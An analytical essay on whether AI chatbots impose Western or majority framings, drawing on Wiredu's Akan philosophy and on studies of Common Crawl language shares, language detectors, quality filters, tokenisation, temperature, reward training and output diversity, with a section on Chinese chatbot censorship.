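The most serious reply concerns choice. Léopold Sédar Senghor, the poet who became Senegal's first president, thought colonisation was evil less because it broke with the past than because it took away Africans' "freedom to choose" which European contributions suited them. On that view, foreign ideas are acceptable, but forcing them on people is wrong. The philosopher Tsenay Serequeberhan answers that Senghor's view is a product of colonial schooling, and that people like him have adopted the coloniser's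 standards. In a chapter on philosophy, Táíwò objects that this reasoning makes it pointless to argue with any African who finds something useful in European thought.

Both have a point. People brought up under one standard tend to prefer it, so the fact that millions choose to use a chatbot does not show that its defaults suit them. But Serequeberhan's argument, as Táíwò reports it, rules out the possibility that an African could freely accept a European idea. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, condemned colonialism and also translated *Julius Caesar* into Swahili. His choice of Shakespeare alone does not show that he was not thinking for himself.

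### Wiredu's middle position

Wiredu, who spent much of his career trying to decolonise philosophy, offers a way to tell the two situations apart. He wanted to remove only the *undue* influence of the colonial past, because he thought it would be madness to reject a valid idea over who had brought it. He had finished his philosophy degree in Ghana in 1958 without once hearing the phrase "African philosophy". Wiredu (1995), in *The Need for Conceptual Decolonization in African Philosophy*, identifies language, religion and politics as the main routes by which foreign categories came to overlay African thought. He also wanted philosophers to use African concepts on the most technical modern problems.

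Wiredu's method starts with translation. The Belgian missionary Placide Tempels had written that for Africans "being is force and force is being". Wiredu tried to put this into Akan and could not, because Akan has no verb for bare existence. Its nearest expression, *wo ho*, means to be at some place, so a statement about "being" prompts the question "being what, or where?" He concluded that Tempels's sentence could not be an Akan belief.

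Wiredu thought that Akan might lack something useful or that the European concept of being might be defective, and that only reasons that depend on neither language could settle which. He tried to give such reasons against the idea that God created the world out of nothing. In Akan, "nothing" always means that something is missing from a place, so absolute nothingness makes no sense in that language. He also argued, without relying on Akan, that causing something differs from merely coming before it, and that if only one being existed, nobody could draw that distinction even in principle. A theologian might answer that divine creation is a special kind of causing, but the theologian and Wiredu would then be arguing by shared rules, as he believed people from different cultures could.

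The rules proposed as a common standard are fairly modest. Wiredu (2005), in *Reflections on Cultural Diversity*, argues that people everywhere survive by acting on perception and inference, and that every society has to reconcile its members' interests. When one country accuses another of an unprovoked attack at the United Nations, the accused country's delegates deny it or claim provocation rather than say "OK we did it, so what?" Akan elders tell a speaker who contradicts himself that there is no conflict in truth, a principle of logic that European textbooks also teach. Elsewhere Wiredu argues that people from different cultures could not communicate unless they shared some concepts. This shows that some common ground exists, but not that any particular European standard is part of it. *Cultural Universals and Particulars in the Philosophy of Kwasi Wiredu* (2010) finds inconsistencies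 in his position but adds causality to his list of universals.

Wiredu also asked for fair comparisons. The anthropologist Robin Horton had compared African traditional thought with Western science and concluded that African traditional thought was closed to alternatives. According to The Elephant, Wiredu replied that Horton should have compared religion with religion and science with science.

Wiredu argues that "due reflection" frees a mind from colonisation, so an African who becomes a Christian has been colonised only if they did not weigh the reasons for converting. This is a better test than Serequeberhan's, because an African can pass it by accepting a European idea as well as by rejecting one. Critics of AI can also apply it by checking whether people examine the concepts in a chatbot's answer or adopt them without question.

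### A remedy, a person and a field

A common standard does different things depending on whether the question is about a fact, a concept or a norm.

Suppose a healer says that an infusion cures malaria. Whether it clears the parasite from a patient's blood doesn't depend on whether the patient is in Kumasi or Geneva. Malarial fevers come and go, so a patient who feels better after drinking the infusion might have felt better anyway, and researchers have to compare similar patients who did and did not take it. If each tradition certified its own remedies, most of the people who died after relying on useless ones would be local. Wiredu sees no serious doubt that science applies everywhere, provided that indigenous knowledge such as herbal medicine gets due recognition.

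Artemisinin, now a mainstay of malaria treatment, shows why that condition matters. Chinese researchers extracted it from sweet wormwood in the early 1970s, after finding the plant recommended for fevers in old medical texts. They would have missed it if they had considered only remedies from modern journals. Trials are a good common standard for whether a remedy works, but testing only published claims can destroy knowledge. A chatbot does not wrong the healer by recommending proven drugs, but it makes a factual mistake if it treats an untested remedy as ineffective.

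The Akan word *onipa* can mean a human being or someone who has earned a certain standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, Wiredu holds that people achieve personhood in degrees, by supporting a household, helping relatives and joining in communal work. Everyone has an *okra*, which guarantees basic respect however little they achieve. The Akan hold no funeral for an infant and expect the parents to carry on as normal. On Wiredu's reading, this is because the infant, though it matters, has not yet become a person in the fuller sense.

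The Akan philosopher Kwame Gyekye disagrees. He thinks everyone is a person from the start because humans have the capacity for reason, and he cites Kant in support. He takes the Akan to be judging a wicked man's character when they say that he "is not a person". He attributes the difference in funerals to social standing.

If a model used the ordinary English sense of "person" here, the funeral custom would look like indifference to dead babies, and a distinctive way of praising and blaming people would be lost. A model that confidently reported *the* Akan view would also mislead, because two leading Akan philosophers dispute what it is. Yet a common standard is partly justified here. Both men argue from the same idioms and customs, and an outsider who knows the evidence can follow the argument and take a side. Both agree that every human being is owed basic respect.

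Who should inherit land is a question about norms that no experiment could answer. The Akan trace descent through the mother, so a man's land traditionally passed to relatives such as his sister's sons, and his own children had no claim. Wiredu separates morality, which he thinks is the same everywhere, from custom, which may vary. His moral test is a version of the Golden Rule, that you should not treat others in a way you would reject if your positions were reversed. He argues that polygamy passes this test because a Ghanaian man about to marry a second wife could sincerely accept the arrangement if he imagined himself as a wife. He therefore regards the missionaries' ban on polygamy as an imposition.

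This test is weak because the man answers for the woman. Spivak made the same objection to the debate over widow-burning. A better test would be to ask the wives. For land, that would mean asking the widow who had farmed the field for twenty years as well as the nephew who stood to receive it. A single inheritance code could secure her a living, but it could also break up a system in which the mother's family owes support to all its members. In 1985 Ghana's government gave spouses and children a share of what a person had acquired and not willed to anyone, but left family land under custom. Ghanaians themselves disagreed about "the Akan rule", so anyone who insisted that outsiders respect it would have been taking one side.

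### Chinese models and the word "Western"

"Western" is an uncertain label for what critics object to, because many of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. The cases critics cite can also differ widely. Mollema's examples include the refusal of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to discuss the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Farfan (2025), in *"Who Is Ai Weiwei?" DeepSeek Refuses to Say*, asked DeepSeek twelve questions about art and politics. When asked who Ai Weiwei is, it replied that it could not answer and that it was designed to be "helpful and harmless". ChatGPT described five of Ai's works, along with his detention and exile.

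Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, asked the chatbot about Ai. In Chinese, it declined to discuss "specific cases" and praised the government. In English, it wrote about 700 words on how he had challenged the authorities. Several of its English answers on other subjects, including the camps in Xinjiang, appeared in full and vanished about two seconds later. Evidently the model could produce the information and something else removed it, so the cause was not a gap in the training data. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots followed the official line even when the test accounts were set to New York.

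This is state censorship. The Chinese government requires it, the user can usually see that something is missing, and removing the controls would restore much of the answer. Epistemic colonisation, as critics describe it, can happen without anyone ordering it, and the answer looks complete. Ai also does not represent another way of knowing. The facts about his detention are true by anyone's standard, and Hyperallergic's *Ai Weiwei Speaks Out On DeepSeek's Chilling Responses* reports that he responded to the refusals by accusing the Communist Party of denying "universally accepted values".

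Some other answers are harder to classify. Li reports that DeepSeek, asked in Chinese about food in Taiwan, tied it to the traditional culture of "the Chinese nation", and that it also called Taiwan's highest mountain the highest peak in eastern China. When Farfan asked for museums in Tibet, DeepSeek named none and praised the Party's leadership. These answers replace one account of a place with another and present the result as plain description. For Tibetans, this replacement, in which the West has no part, is closer to what Macaulay intended for India than anything in the Akan example.

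"Western" is also too broad for many of the cases it is meant to cover. Wiredu warned that Western thought contains many ways of conceiving things, and Rodney is absent from the chatbots' answers because one school of economics has crowded out another. It is more informative to name the particular standard, such as mainstream development economics or the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, and to say whose knowledge it displaces.

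### Whether "colonialism" is only a metaphor

The word "colonialism" has also drawn objections. In "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor", a 2012 article about settler societies, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life. In their view, talk of decolonising schools or minds lets settlers feel better while they keep the land. A company that added African philosophy to its training data and called this decolonisation would be open to the same charge. Quinn Slobodian objects to the term "data colonialism" for a different reason, that it distracts from ordinary capitalism.

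The usual answer is to break colonialism into parts and look for them in the AI industry. Mollema takes four from Couldry and Mejias: the appropriation of resources, unequal social relations that secure it, an unequal division of the proceeds, and ideologies that justify the arrangement. Companies that collect the world's writing, keep most of the profit and describe the result as progress for humanity arguably show all four.

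The answer shows that the comparison has content, but it does not fully address Slobodian's point. A nineteenth-century mining company in its own country could also show all four, and few people would call that colonialism. Foreign rule, or a hierarchy of peoples that foreign rule left behind, would set the colonial cases apart. Mollema's later retreat to "coloniality" relies on that hierarchy, and Táíwò would ask him to show in each case how colonialism enters the explanation and why it explains more than the alternatives. Global differences in pay may explain most of the low wages of data workers in Nairobi. Colonial schools and missions explain much of the conversion of Akan ideas into European categories, a process Wiredu documented decades before ChatGPT appeared.

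## Which knowledge gets into the training data

The Neeruganti elders of Bengaluru know which channels to clear and when to let water through from one lake to the next. A model can learn any of that in training only if somebody writes it down and puts it online, a crawler finds the page, software recognises its language, and a quality filter accepts it. If half of all material passed each of those five steps, about 3 per cent would reach the training set, even if nobody had decided to exclude anything.

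### Knowledge that never becomes text

Losses at the first two hurdles are the hardest to study, because a data set contains no trace of what nobody ever wrote. Some knowledge is also hard to write down even when its holders are willing to share it. An elder could dictate that a sluice should open after heavy rain, but how heavy the rain must be might depend on the soil, the level of the next lake down and what the farmers have planted, which the elder would judge by looking. A transcript of the rule would leave out most of that judgement. It would also make one elder's version the standard one, much as codification did with Hindu law.

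This limit also applies to the knowledge of surgeons and violinists, so it is not specific to non-Western knowledge. But surgery has an enormous written literature that a model can learn a good deal from, while very little has been written about the upkeep of Bengaluru's lakes.

People may also write a language every day without producing any text that a web crawler can collect. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* acknowledges that its figures leave out WhatsApp and text messages. It adds that models are not trained on private messages either, so a language written mainly in such messages is still absent from the training data.

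### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl, the public archive that many developers start from, does not sample the web evenly. It says one crawl began from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, 2 million sitemap pages and 3 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. The last list is an attempt to correct the imbalance, and the organisation also asks speakers of such languages to suggest sites. According to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), 67 people had helped to add just over 4,700 addresses in about a year, a tiny number compared with the 1.97 billion pages crawled in March 2026.

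*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages in that March crawl. The shares come from CLD2, the language detector Common Crawl uses for its own statistics. The last column here is the number of pages divided by the number of speakers, including people who learned the language later in life.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
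|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 540 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 870 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 900 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 90 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 160 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 35 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 11 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 2.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 5 |

Icelandic has about two pages for every speaker, while Tagalog has one page for every 400. The detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, but that would not explain this gap, because both languages use the Latin alphabet. Western languages do not always rank higher in the table. Japanese has more pages per speaker than Spanish, which a European empire spread across the Americas, and Chinese has few for a language with a rich and powerful state behind it. Wealth and publishing habits evidently matter as well as colonial history.

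A language's share is also a poor guide to how much its speakers have contributed. Burkert and colleagues note that the Philippine web is mostly in English. A Filipino who writes in English about fishing adds local knowledge to the archive, but the page counts towards English's 41 per cent, as would Walter Rodney's books.

Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, African domain endings such as .ng and .ke account for 0.61 per cent of pages, up from 0.03 per cent in 2009. European endings account for 29.70 per cent, and Poland's .pl alone has three times Africa's share. Nearly 45 per cent of pages are on .com or .net domains, which don't identify a continent. These must include many African sites, so the true African share is higher, though probably still small.

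These shares describe the raw material, to which developers add books, licensed archives and transcripts. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish the final mix. Some of the English text is also AI-generated, and such text is spreading faster on English-only pages than on others.

### How many languages are missing

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, which dates from October 2025, tries to measure the gap for all 7,613 living languages. It gives each language two scores:

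- Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how securely the language passes from one generation to the next. The rating runs from 0 (international) to 10 (extinct).
- Digitality combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the Open Language Archives catalogue and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data sets.

The study puts vitality and digitality on a common scale and subtracts the first from the second. A negative result means a language's vitality is higher than its digital presence. The study sorts the languages into four groups. "Strongholds" (33 per cent) are high on both scores and "Fading Voices" (36 per cent) are low on both. "Digital Echoes" (6 per cent) have more online presence than their shrinking communities would suggest, often because of religious use or historical prestige. "Invisible Giants" (27 per cent,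 about 2,000 languages) have high vitality and almost no digital presence.

The figure of 2,000 depends on where the study divided the languages. The stated dividing line is the median of each score, but the study also puts 60 per cent of languages above the median for vitality, and no more than half can be above a median. The line must have been somewhere else, perhaps at the zero point on the charts. The abstract describes the Invisible Giants as "languages spoken by millions", but only a few hundred languages in the world have a million speakers or more. The description in a later passage, "collectively spoken by millions", must be the correct reading, which means that many of the 2,000 languages are quite small.

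The study's contrast between Javanese and Icelandic, which has far fewer speakers, holds wherever the cutoff is set. The table above shows how well resourced Icelandic is.

The study explains its results less convincingly than it describes them. Its map shows the invisible languages concentrated in Africa, Asia and the Indigenous Americas, and it concludes that colonial hierarchies have carried over into AI. But neither score includes colonial rule, income, schooling or internet access. Colonial rule shaped some of the other three, so the conclusion may well be partly right. Researchers could test it by comparing languages whose speakers have the same wealth and internet access but different colonial histories.

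### When software misreads the language

Part of the absence the study measured may come from its method. It identified web languages with two automatic tools, and most such tools can recognise only a small fraction of the world's languages. CLD2 covers 160, according to Common Crawl (2024). *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at about 200. A page in one of the other 7,000 or so languages gets a wrong label or none. Developers usually sort pages by language first, so the page is then left out or filed under another language.

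Language detectors also make the opposite mistake and fill the data for small languages with text in other languages. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), the announcement of the same work, gives some examples. A detector labelled an English citation about the names of Nigeria's states as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, and a French checklist for rating lodgings as Maltese. When a language has only a few thousand genuine pages, a small error rate on hundreds of millions of English pages can produce enough mislabelled pages to outnumber them.

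Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than eighty annotators to label web text in 109 languages and ran eight popular language detectors on it. None did well on every kind of text. The usual tests, which use clean, formal writing, had overstated accuracy on web pages for many languages. The annotators worked from pages that existing detectors had already picked out, because languages such as Dagbani are too rare online to find in a random sample. The results therefore provide little evidence about pages that every detector missed.

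The detectors also affect what kind of text survives. Those that cover more than a few hundred languages learn most of the smaller ones from religious writing, because one collection of Bible translations covers over 1,000 languages and little else does. A detector that has learned a language from scripture is best at recognising pages that resemble scripture. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID, a widely used detector, favours religious pages when it sorts web text. A language can thus enter a training set mainly as a translation of a book that missionaries brought. That translation would not teach a model much about how the language's speakers farm or settle disputes, even if they value the book highly and, by Wiredu's test, accepted it after due reflection.

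### How a quality filter works

Much of the web is spam, menus and broken text, so developers throw most of it away. Simple rules remove pages that are too short or too repetitive. Many developers then use a classifier, which works like this:

1. The developer chooses a reference set of text that counts as good.
2. The developer takes a sample of ordinary web pages for contrast.
3. A small program learns to tell the two apart. A common type turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists over the page, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates how likely it is that the page came from the reference set.
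4. The program scores every page, and the developer keeps those above a threshold.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) examines 16 filters, including one modelled on the filter for Google's PaLM. This filter scores pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, rather than Common Crawl in general. It does not check whether a page is true. A false article in the style of an encyclopaedia could easily score 0.8, while an accurate transcript of an elder talking about sluices might score 0.1 because of its hesitations and dialect words.

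The classifier can also pick up unintended features. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that one filter gave higher scores to shorter text, apparently because of its reference set. In partial defence of filtering, the study also found that filters improve models mainly by removing the worst pages, and that the pages they keep do not especially resemble the reference set. If so, a developer could use a looser threshold and lose less unusual writing, although the best threshold also depends on the available computing power.

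*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested quality filters that keep only the top 10 or 20 per cent of text. So little Arabic text remained that the researchers had to repeat it ten times at the 10 per cent threshold and five times at the 20 per cent threshold. A threshold that leaves more than enough text in English can leave so little in another language that the same pages must be reused.

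Developers outside the West also have to choose a reference set. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, treats curated collections, including one of news articles, as good text and raw web text as bad. Arabic news is written in the formal standard language, so everyday Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic would probably score low and be excluded by an Arabic standard rather than a Western one.

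### Whose writing the filters remove

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifiers may remove good text written in dialects, colloquial language or the speech of particular social groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters of a related kind, which remove toxic or sexual text, on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. One of these, which Google's researchers used to clean the well-known C4 data set, rejects any text containing a word from a list of sexual terms, whatever the context.

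Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 99.3 per cent of those mentioning Central Americans, 61.4 per cent of those mentioning women and 47.3 per cent of those mentioning men. The figures were 76.8 per cent for transgender people and 48.5 per cent for cisgender people. Because the sample excludes sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages do not show how much of all web text about each group the list would remove. Of the same sentences about Central Americans, another filter flagged 8.1 per cent and a third flagged 0.4 per cent, so what is removed depends heavily on which filter a developer picks.

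Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, which is decent evidence that crude filters remove a lot of harmless text. The figure is not a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the automatic systems disagreed. Two students also cannot speak for everyone the sentences mention.

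The study doesn't show whether filters remove local knowledge, because it counted mentions of groups and ignored who was writing. A memoir by a Guatemalan would count the same as a sex advert that mentions one. A better test would run pages whose authors and communities are known, in several languages, through the filters that developers use. Open data sets and filters make this easy.

### Tokens and the price of a sentence

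Text that passes the filter is then split into tokens. Most current tokenisers start from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. The program that builds the tokeniser merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. Common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in the sample remain split into several. The average number of tokens per word is the tokeniser's *fertility* for that language.

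In Kannada, the main language of Bengaluru, "The lake is full" is *kere tumbide*. The standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Kannada character, so the English sentence takes 16 bytes and the Kannada one, written in Kannada script, takes 34. Before any merging, each byte is a token. Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is then 16 ÷ 4 = 4 for English and 34 ÷ 2 = 17 for Kannada. Comparing fertility exaggerates the difference, because the Kannada sentence has only two words and the English one has four. Users are affected by the total number of tokens, which is the number of words multiplied by fertility, and the Kannada sentence takes about twice as many as the English one.

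Merging shortens both. The English sentence would probably come down to four tokens, one for each word. Suppose the Kannada one came down to eight, a number chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | English | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 4 | 2 |
| Fertility | 1 | 4 |
| Tokens | 4 | 8 |
| Price of a million such sentences, at $5 per million tokens | $20 | $40 |
| Sentences that fit in a 128,000-token context | 32,000 | 16,000 |

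The context is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so on these numbers a Kannada speaker could give the model a document only half as long. The same problem arises in training, where a developer who allots a billion tokens to each language gives Kannada half as many sentences. Developers can narrow the gap with a larger vocabulary or a more balanced sample. A tokeniser makes some people pay more for the same service, although it does not delete anything as a filter does.

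### Why more data is only part of the remedy

Collecting more text should help for some purposes. Burkert and colleagues tested how well more than 50 models could translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, which means that each tenfold increase in share went with about the same gain in quality. Raising Kinyarwanda from roughly 60,000 pages to 600,000 might therefore help as much as raising a bigger language from 6 million to 60 million. The correlation doesn't guarantee this, because developers also put more effort into languages with more text. But newer models are already narrowing the gap between languages.

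However, the test measures whether a model can translate English content into Kinyarwanda. A model could become excellent at that without learning anything that Rwandans know and English speakers do not.

Training data can also gain text about a people without gaining text by them, and a count of pages per language does not distinguish the two. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* points out that commercial language technology still relies on translations and grammars that missionaries produced in colonial times. Adding colonial surveys and travel guides would raise a community's share of the data and make a model better at repeating what outsiders thought of it. In Spivak's terms, the portrait of the community would become more detailed, but someone else would still be its proxy.

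Some communities, as Michael Sherbert pointed out, do not want certain knowledge collected at all. For example, a song that only initiated people may hear has rules about who learns it, when and from whom. Once the words are in a training set, anyone can ask for them. Common Crawl says that content in a language ultimately belongs to its linguistic community, and its crawler follows websites' instructions to stay out. But website owners write those instructions. If a museum has put a century-old recording and its transcript online, the museum decides whether the crawler may take them, and the singer's descendants may not know that the page exists.

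## How training turns the majority view into the default

Suppose that nine out of ten passages about why some countries are poor attribute it to weak institutions, and the tenth attributes it to colonial extraction, as Walter Rodney did. A model that matched these hypothetical proportions would give Rodney's explanation in one answer out of ten. McKenna and Tshuma asked four chatbots such a question, and none gave his explanation. But even if every chatbot matched the proportions exactly, all four would omit it about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), so this result can't show whether training exaggerates the majority view. Other research suggests that it does, in the stages after prediction training.

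### Why prediction copies the data

As in the pizza and biryani example, prediction training moves a model towards the proportions in its data. If the model gives the majority framing a probability of q, its average penalty here is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q). This is lowest, at about 0.33, when q is 0.9. Raising q to 0.99 increases the average penalty to about 0.47, because the model is penalised much more for the one passage in ten that doesn't use the majority framing.

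*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a well-trained predictor should not be systematically overconfident, because if it could reduce its penalty just by giving more probability to the answers it already favours, its training would not have reached a minimum. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and notes that models may lose this calibration after post-training.

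Pretraining teaches a model to match the data that survived filtering, which is already lopsided. The match can also be poor when data are scarce. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted small models to artificial languages with known probabilities and found that estimation error alone could leave a model with fewer effective choices than its data. Some one-sidedness may therefore arise before anyone rates the model's answers.

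### Temperature

When a model answers, software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, after a setting called temperature has reshaped them. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, explains that the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

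new probability of i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all options j)

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and rescaling gives about 0.988 and 0.012. Out of 1,000 students who asked the question, 12 would get Rodney's explanation instead of 100. (The software applies temperature to one token at a time, so the figures are exact only if a single token settles the framing.)

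Developers have good reason to lower the temperature, because a model's vocabulary contains many unlikely words that are individually rare but together come up often enough to produce strange sentences. However, the formula uses only probabilities, so it treats a rare but sound explanation the same as a rare mistake.

### How rewards change the probabilities

Temperature leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas post-training alters its parameters. Developers usually begin by having the model imitate example answers. They then use preferences between pairs of answers to train it towards answers that would earn a high reward. To stop it drifting too far, many methods subtract a penalty for departing from the old model, with a number β setting the penalty's strength. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution to this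 trade-off:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results again need rescaling to add up to 1. Take β = 1 and suppose the majority framing earns 1 more unit of reward than the minority one. The majority's 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 2.718 ≈ 2.446, while the minority's stays at 0.1. After rescaling, the majority's share is 2.446 ÷ 2.546 ≈ 0.96. If the minority framing earns 1 more unit instead, its share is 0.272 ÷ 1.172 ≈ 0.23.

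| | Majority framing | Minority framing |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the data | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5, no rewards | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Majority earns 1 more, β = 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Minority earns 1 more, β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Minority earns 1 more, β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The formula applies equally to both framings, since the advantage multiplies the odds of whichever framing has it by 2.718. But the minority framing starts so far behind that even if raters preferred it, users could still mostly see the majority framing. With β = 1, the minority framing would need an advantage of about 2.2 to appear equally often. If the majority framing has the reward advantage and the company then sets the temperature to 0.5, the two effects compound, and Rodney's explanation appears about once in 600 answers.

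*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this formula, an answer whose probability starts above zero never falls to zero. One in 600 is still unlikely, however, and an answer that starts at zero stays there. If the model has never learned any of what the Neeruganti elders know, no reward could make that knowledge appear in its answers.

The majority framing can gain even if raters don't dislike Rodney. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and compared their ratings for helpfulness. People tended to favour the answer to which a base model (one with prediction training only) gave a higher probability. The effect was about the same whether the base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 or the Chinese GLM 4.5. If reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's old probability, with weight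 α, then the formula raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but it is built into the model. The paper's estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, the shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would become roughly 0.97 and 0.03, even if the two answers were equally good. This is only a rough illustration, because the paper estimated α from per-token averages.

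### Who decides what earns a reward

Besides instructing human raters, companies increasingly use models to compare answers. Anthropic has published its main instructions as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company intends its model Claude to have. The document lists five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that Anthropic also uses the document to generate training text and rank responses. An earlier version, from 2023, drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration has wider international agreement behind it than most texts,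 but Anthropic still chose to use it.

When a model's training data is public, outsiders can see where the example answers came from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the data behind Olmo 3, an American open-weight model. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version also learned from answers by OpenAI's models, and a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs. An American model can thus get some of its habits from Chinese models, which is another reason to be wary of the word "Western".

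Hiring raters from more countries would help less than expected if they all see the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that answers from one Llama model overwhelmingly favoured "self-expression" values rather than traditional or survival-oriented ones, and that this skewed the human preferences recorded in the data. A Ghanaian rater choosing between two answers about what gives life to the body cannot pick *okra* if neither answer mentions it.

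In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024), a researcher at IBM, argues that earlier writers on AI missed a form of coloniality at work here, which Varshney calls moral absolutism. A powerful company treats its own ethics as universally correct and leaves no room for others. By this definition, a company that publishes its principles is still open to the charge if people elsewhere cannot change them.

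### What happens to the range of views

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt at every stage of Olmo 3's post-training and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference pairs | Rewards for checkable results | Variety left |
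|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to rewards kept 93 per cent. So most of the loss in this model came from imitating a narrow set of examples, a stage the reward formula doesn't describe. One of Think's steepest losses, 78 per cent, was on prompts about contested values. Meanwhile, the wording of answers often became more varied, so the models were making similar points in different words.

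Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. The measure also doesn't show whose views remained.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a test closer to the example of the two framings. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and asked 200 times. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time. They also tested OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, at every stage of training. The average gap between the requested and actual shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, was already 0.24 in the base model and rose with each later stage, to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44.

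Post-training can make a model's answers more alike while including more views in each one. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, used 84 unfinished sentences to compare Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained model described the proposal neutrally. Given a sentence about abortion, the post-trained model listed arguments on both sides. The spread of the model's internal partisan scores shrank more than fourfold after post-training. A student who asks only once is probably better off with a balanced list than with one partisan answer picked at random. But somebody still has to decide which sides belong on the list, and the sides here are those of American politics. McKenna and Tshuma complain that Rodney's side was missing from the list altogether.

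People sometimes want uniform answers. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by the kind of variety that would be useful. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time, while a question about a historical figure can have several factual perspectives. Whether an infusion clears malaria parasites is a question of the first kind, unlike who should inherit land among the Akan.

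### Whether multilingual models think in English

If a model turned every question into English before working on it, a Twi speaker would get English concepts translated into Twi, however good the translation. Researchers have tried to find out whether models do this by looking at their intermediate states, the long lists of numbers a model computes between reading a word and producing the next one. One technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an intermediate state to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

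Several such studies support the view that models work internally in something close to English. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), Schut and colleagues found that models' internal states aligned more closely with English even when the input was in another language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested models in 11 languages, cutting off their written reasoning partway through to see when the correct answer had already formed. The internal path to the answer was much the same in every language and broadly matched the English one, though the effect was weaker in languages with little text.

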